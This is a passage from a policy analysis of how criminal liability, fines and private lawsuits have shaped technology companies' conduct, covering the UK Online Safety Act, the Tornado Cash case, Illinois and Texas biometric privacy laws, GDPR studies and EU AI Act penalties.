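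When Ofcom demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company unlawfully fails to answer, the named manager also commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. A separate offence applies if a company, without a reasonable excuse, disobeys an Ofcom order to fix a breach of certain child protection duties. An officer who consented to the disobedience, or whose neglect contributed to it, can face up to two years in prison. The government agreed to this offence in January 2023 after nearly 50 of its own MPs backed a tougher proposal.

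No senior manager appears to have faced charges by the end of 2025. Ofcom instead imposed civil fines, including one of £20,000 in October 2025 on the message board 4chan for ignoring its requests for information. The main duties took effect only in March and July 2025, so the lack of prosecutions could mean that managers obeyed, that cases were still being prepared or that Ofcom preferred fines.

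There is some evidence on the effects of the Act as a whole. Visits to Pornhub from the UK fell by 47% in the two weeks after age checks became compulsory, according to the analytics company Similarweb, but downloads of software that disguises a user's location also rose sharply. Neither change shows how much the threat of prison mattered, since the sites also faced large fines. In December 2024 the operator of a London cycling forum announced plans to close it, citing the cost of compliance and personal liability. This was an actual decision rather than a lobbyist's forecast, but it does not show how many other sites did the same.

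The information offence is probably the easiest one in this section to adapt to AI. Under a British-style rule, OpenAI would have had to name an executive who was personally responsible for a full answer to California's subpoenas. The executive would know exactly what the state wanted and by when, so the rule should discourage very little lawful work. A court would also not have to decide whether a model is dangerous, because the crime is failing to give the regulator the evidence. An American version would have to respect the executive's right against self-incrimination.

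The order-based offence would be harder to copy. It depends on a regulator that has already investigated the company and can order it to fix specific problems, and the American frontier AI laws give no agency that power over safety testing.

It has also been a crime in Britain since 2016 for a senior manager to make a decision that causes a bank to fail, if the manager knew of the risk and behaved far below the standard that could reasonably be expected. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted. A prosecutor would have to show that one decision brought down the bank, and a similar offence for AI would raise the same difficulty after a disaster with many causes. Any effect on bankers' behaviour would be difficult to separate from the effects of the many other reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

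### The Tornado Cash prosecution

Tornado Cash hides the origin of cryptocurrency by mixing many users' money. American authorities say that criminals, including North Korean hackers, laundered more than $7 billion through it. Roman Storm, one of its three founders, was arrested in August 2023. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, to launder money and to violate sanctions. They did not accuse him of stealing any of the money, so his case is an unusually direct test of when a developer is responsible for what strangers do with software.

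In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting count, for which prosecutors relied on a provision about moving money that the operators know came from crime. The jury could not agree on the other two counts. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, notes that he must still be sentenced whatever happens on the remaining charges.

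Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him despite the verdict. At a hearing in April 2026, a prosecutor told her in response to questions that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime but suggested that maintaining it could be, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that a prosecutor also implied that people whose money had been mixed with criminals' money might be liable. In August 2026, Failla postponed a retrial on the two undecided counts until April 26, 2027, with Storm's motion still unresolved, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

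The two sides disagree mainly about what Storm's knowledge proves. His lawyers say that knowing people misuse software does not prove criminal intent. Prosecutors reply that, beyond writing code, he deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. They also say he kept operating it after the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

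A company such as OpenAI runs its chatbot on its own servers, updates it and charges for it, so it is more like Storm as prosecutors described him than a programmer who only publishes code. It will also receive evidence of misuse. But money transmission has its own criminal statute, and there is no similar statute for supplying answers or computer code, so prosecutors would have the same difficulty proving intent that Florida faces over the university shooting.

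A developer who releases a model for anyone to download is closer to Storm's own account of himself, because the developer cannot later withdraw it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Brownworth, Durfee, Lee and Martin, found that use of Tornado Cash fell immediately and lastingly after the Treasury's sanctions, but that the service kept running. Because the sanctions targeted the service and were not a prosecution of its developer, the finding is better evidence about controlling software after release than about deterring people from writing it. No comparable study appears to have measured whether Storm's arrest discouraged other programmers. Sixty-six organisations asked the government to drop the case, which is evidence that companies are worried, but many of them have a commercial interest in the outcome.

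Other developers cannot easily predict how a similar case would end. Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, said after the verdict that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime and that the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralised services that only automate transactions between users. But prosecutors in New York continued to seek Storm's retrial. In the Netherlands, a court had already sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering, after finding that the tool was by its nature meant for criminals. If an AI company sells its models in several countries, one government could similarly reassure it while another prosecutes it.

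## What have fines and private lawsuits done in other technology regulation?

Technology companies face lawsuits and fines far more often than prosecution, so there is more evidence on how these sanctions change their behaviour. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Illinois and Texas. Both states require companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans. In Illinois the people affected can sue, while in Texas only the attorney general can.

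The table sets these two laws beside California's privacy act and two European laws with much larger fines.

| | Who can act | Maximum | Largest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law | Anyone whose rights a company violates | $5,000 per violation, or the actual loss if greater | $650 million (Facebook) |
| Texas biometric law | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation | $1.4 billion (Meta) |
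| California privacy act | Attorney general and privacy agency; individuals only over data breaches | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional or involving a child, before inflation | $2.75 million (Disney), as of February 2026 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | National regulators; individuals for damages | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | €1.2 billion (Meta) |
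| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None known |

### A new claim for every fingerprint scan

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, a plaintiff can recover $1,000 from a company that was negligent and $5,000 from one that was reckless or broke the law on purpose. The company may also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

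Plaintiffs filed only about two suits a year under Illinois's biometric privacy law (BIPA) from 2008 to 2016, according to *DMCAR Trend #4* by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs need not have suffered any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a 14-year-old boy whose fingerprint the amusement park company Six Flags had scanned for a season pass. The court reasoned that "compliance should not be difficult" (Sidley, 2019). *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 federal cases in 2018 and 173 in 2020. Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down* gives a lower count of nearly 90 for 2020, so the totals depend on the method.

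In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court greatly raised the damages a plaintiff might win. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain, had to scan her fingerprint to use the company's computers. White Castle argued that her claim arose only at the first scan, which would have made her suit too late. The court ruled by four votes to three that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission of the data. The dissenters thought a person loses control of a fingerprint only the first time a company takes it, according to the Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023). White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

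A later case shows how the sums grow. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleges that the Union Pacific railway scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times without proper consent, as Brennan explained in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), a federal appeals court decision. If the violations were intentional, the maximum is:

1,500 × $5,000 = $7.5 million

This sum has almost nothing to do with harm, since the last scan gave the railway no information it had not already gained from the first. In Becker's terms, it would deter too much if companies responded by giving up a useful and lawful technology. The Illinois court said that judges could award less and should not destroy a business, but a company has to decide whether to settle before it knows what a judge will do. In 2022, in the first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict, a judge ordered the railway BNSF to pay $228 million. He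 later threw out the award because damages were discretionary, and the two sides settled for $75 million.

### What happened when Illinois cut the damages

The court had invited the legislature to clarify the law, and the legislature amended it in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method, the person can now recover only once. The most Clay could recover for the collection would fall from $7.5 million to $5,000. In April 2026, Brennan's court held that the amendment also covers cases plaintiffs had already filed.

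Plaintiffs filed 362 BIPA class actions in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, according to Duane Morris figures that Legal Newsline reported. The drop from 2024 to 2025 was about 65%. Mondaq (2025) reported a separate count that showed a 59% fall after the amendment. Yearly settlements also fell, from more than $252 million in 2022, as Legal Newsline reported, to $136.6 million in 2025.

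Duane Morris attributes the drop in lawsuits mostly to the amendment, saying that plaintiffs' lawyers moved to more lucrative statutes. That is plausible, because the amendment cut the maximum for collecting the data from $100 million to $100,000 for an employer that negligently scanned 100 workers 1,000 times each. But many employers had probably also started asking for consent after six years of heavy litigation, which would have reduced lawsuits even without the amendment. The filing counts alone cannot separate these explanations.

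If the amendment did cause most of the fall, the standard deterrence formula has a weakness. Becker treated the probability of punishment and the size of the penalty as separate choices, but private enforcement links them because lawyers choose cases based on what they can earn. A legislature that halves damages may therefore cut the expected penalty by much more than half.

Most of the companies sued were not technology companies. Of the 909 federal cases that Fensom and colleagues examined, 52% involved fingerprints, and manufacturers and retailers accounted for 44%. Many concerned the clocks that workers use to record their shifts. Private suits reached employers that an attorney general would probably have ignored, but at a high cost. BIPA settlements had totaled more than $1 billion over a decade, according to the law firm Duane Morris's yearly review (2024).

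However, private suits cannot make a company pay money it doesn't have. Clearview AI, which built a face-search tool from billions of online photos, could not afford to compensate the people who sued it under BIPA and other laws. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation. The plaintiffs now benefit if the company they accused of violating their privacy grows. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union did more to change Clearview's conduct, because the company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide.

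### One enforcer and two billion-dollar settlements

Texas passed its biometric law in 2009, but according to the law firm Hunton, its attorney general did not use it in court until 2022, when the state sued Meta, Facebook's parent company. Starting in 2011, Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature had scanned the faces in users' photos to suggest whom to tag. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, which the Texas Attorney General's Office called the largest settlement any single state had obtained.

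Google followed with a $1.375 billion settlement, which Texas finalized in October 2025 (Texas Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Finalizes Historic Settlement with Google*, 2025). The settlement covers claims about location tracking and private browsing as well as biometric data, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the firm that represented Texas. Google admitted no wrongdoing and described the claims as old (Inquirer, *Texas secures $1.38 billion settlement with Google*).

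Google had also won lower-court rulings in both cases earlier that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025). A company that is winning may still pay a large sum if an appeal could leave it owing up to $25,000 for each of millions of violations. Huge potential penalties are therefore effective, but a settlement is weak evidence that the company broke the law.

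Facebook's two settlements allow the best comparison of the two designs, because they concerned similar face recognition by the same company. Facebook paid Illinois users $650 million in a class action that a judge approved in 2021, as Lathan (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Texas obtained more than twice as much, but it has more than twice as many people. Using 2020 census populations:

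Illinois: $650 million ÷ 12.8 million residents = $51 each

Texas: $1.4 billion ÷ 29.1 million residents = $48 each

For one very large defendant, then, the choice of enforcer made almost no difference to the price, but it did affect who received the money. Illinois users who filed claims got nearly $400 each, whereas the Texas attorney general's office did not say where its money would go, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The choice probably mattered far more to ordinary employers. A factory with a fingerprint time clock could easily face a class action in Illinois but had almost no chance of facing a case in Texas.

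The Texas record also depends heavily on one person. Attorney General Ken Paxton cited his settlements while running for the U.S. Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases*. By comparison, 40 states obtained a combined $391.5 million from Google over location tracking in 2022, an average of about $10 million each. A state that relies on its attorney general may get thirteen quiet years followed by two very large settlements, and companies cannot easily predict when enforcement will pick up or subside.

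### Products that companies withheld

Companies have withheld similar products from both Illinois and Texas. In 2018 Google launched a popular feature that matched users' selfies to faces in paintings, but not in those two states. Texas had not yet sued anyone under its biometric law, so the size of the possible penalty alone may have deterred Google. In 2025 Google said that its tool for editing photos by conversation was unavailable in the same two states, according to Android Authority. Google did not explain why, but Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* pointed out that the missing features need Google's face-grouping tool.

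Whether these decisions show deterrence or a chilling effect depends on the product. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Amazon told reporters that it would not offer Familiar Faces, which recognises visitors through its Ring doorbell cameras, in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. The camera would have to scan everyone who came to the door, including people who had never agreed to it. If that is unlawful, the laws worked as intended. Google's photo editor is harder to classify because customers might gladly consent to face grouping in their own pictures, but no one has asked the friends who appear in them.

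Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition everywhere in November 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and unclear rules, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024). The shutdown came months after a judge approved the Illinois settlement and before Texas sued. The timing suggests that one state's private lawsuits can change a product worldwide, though Meta also faced pressure from federal regulators and Europe.

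Apple found a way to keep its product by leaving customers' face and fingerprint data on their own devices, under their control. An Illinois appeals court held in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) that the company therefore did not possess or collect the data. A company facing a clear rule and a large penalty can sometimes redesign a product instead of withdrawing it. This is better for the public than fines or the loss of the service, and it is easier when engineers know exactly what the law forbids.

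### California's small privacy penalties

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gives people the right to see and delete their data and to stop companies from selling it. The attorney general enforces it alongside the privacy agency whose board narrowed its own rules. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches.

The penalties have been far smaller than those in Texas. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022, and the farm supplies chain Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025, the agency's largest fine at the time. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million because customers who opted out on one device or service could still have their data shared through another. That equaled about 15 minutes of Disney's revenue, though it was the attorney general's largest settlement under the act at the time.

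The maximum penalties do not explain this gap, because even $2,500 for each of a million customers would be $2.5 billion, far more than California settled for. The amount an attorney general is willing to demand can matter as much as the legal maximum. California got more from Google, which paid $93 million in 2023 over location tracking, but that case used the state's older consumer protection laws. Google paid about $2.40 per Californian, compared with $47 per Texan for Texas's wider set of claims.

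Small penalties may still be enough when a legal duty is cheap to meet. Consumer Reports tested 214 data brokers in 2020, around the time enforcement began. At 42.5% of them, at least one of three volunteers could not find the required link for opting out of data sales. A year later, the attorney general said that 75% of the businesses his office had warned had fixed their violations within the 30-day cure period. Adding a link costs little, so a warning gave companies enough reason to do it. The two figures cover different groups of companies, and neither shows how many violators the office never contacted.

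### Did Europe's data protection law drive companies away?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set much higher maximum fines. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps, it estimated that the loss would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third.

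The law is a likely cause of the changes, which came soon after it took effect. But the study mainly compares the same store before and after the law, and Google was also removing low-quality apps during this period. The number of departures also overstates the immediate loss, because many apps in the store had few users. The larger estimate depends on how many of the apps that were never built would have become popular. It also leaves out the value of better privacy, so it can't show whether the law's benefits outweighed its harms.

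Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States in a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The American comparison is useful but imperfect, because American investment was growing quickly for its own reasons in 2018 and many American startups with European customers also had to obey the GDPR. The study covered only the first few months, when investors knew least about how regulators would behave, so it is better evidence of a short-term drop than of a lasting one.

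Some of the early reaction faded. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, which made the market more concentrated and benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely. Websites apparently went back to their old habits where they saw little chance of punishment, as Becker's formula would predict.

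Many websites that asked for consent did so badly. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 British websites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal legal standard. So in the law's early years, some companies pulled back substantially while many others violated it. A very high maximum fine can deter cautious companies but not careless ones if regulators seldom impose it.

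Specific orders seem to have worked better. In January 2022 France's privacy regulator fined Google €150 million under a related law because its websites made refusing cookies (small files that track users) harder than accepting them. It also ordered Google to fix this within three months or pay €100,000 a day. Google introduced a "reject all" button that April. The daily penalty was small for Google, so the clear instruction and the risk of further fines probably mattered more.

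Orders can also cause sudden disruption. When Italy's regulator objected to ChatGPT on privacy grounds in March 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service from the country for about four weeks, until it had made changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the website GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get around such blocks rose, which may explain part of the recovery. The episode supports both sides, because the order changed OpenAI's conduct quickly but also briefly deprived people of a useful service.

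How easily a company leaves a market also depends on what it would lose. More than 1,000 American news sites were still blocking European visitors two months after the GDPR took effect. One was the Los Angeles Times, which later had to comply with California's privacy act because it could not realistically block readers in its home state.

### A fine that grows with the company

The EU's AI Act uses percentage-based fines for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. All of these developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, gives it misleading information or denies it access to a model. It gained this power in August 2026, but models released before August 2025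 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The second figure matters only for a developer with less than €500 million in turnover. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is:

3% × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

A $1.2 billion fine is about 11 days of the company's revenue and 1,200 times the $1 million cap for a first violation under the American frontier AI laws. The company takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. If skipping required tests saved it $20 million, a $1.2 billion fine would deter it as long as the chance of having to pay were above 1.7%.

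Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, the largest to date under the GDPR, was about 1% of its revenue, although the law allowed up to 4%. If the Commission imposed a quarter of its AI Act maximum, the fine would be $300 million. The chance of being fined would then have to be 6.7% to deter a violation, which is higher but which a competent regulator could still achieve.

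A maximum fine based on a percentage of revenue does not deter every company. Larkfield has $2 billion in revenue, so its maximum is $60 million. With a 25% chance of punishment, the expected cost is $15 million, which is less than the $20 million it saves, so Larkfield still skips the tests. Setting the maximum at the larger of a percentage of revenue and a multiple of the gain would cover companies of both sizes.

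The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against a general-purpose model developer under these rules by early December 2026. It is too early to conclude much from four months without a fine, since the Commission investigated the social network X for two years under another EU law before fining it €120 million in December 2025.

In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the AI Act's duties, saying the code created legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta had earlier delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of a dispute over using Europeans' posts as training data, so that delay is evidence about privacy law rather than the AI Act's fines.

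The chilling effect could be strongest for companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so a 3% fine would be $12 billion. That is ten times the maximum for the $40 billion developer, even if both had released the same model and made the same mistake. If selling the model in Europe would earn Alphabet $500 million a year, a 5% chance of the full fine would be an expected loss of $600 million, more than a year of those sales. Alphabet could reasonably withhold the model, as Google already does with some photo features in Illinois and Texas.
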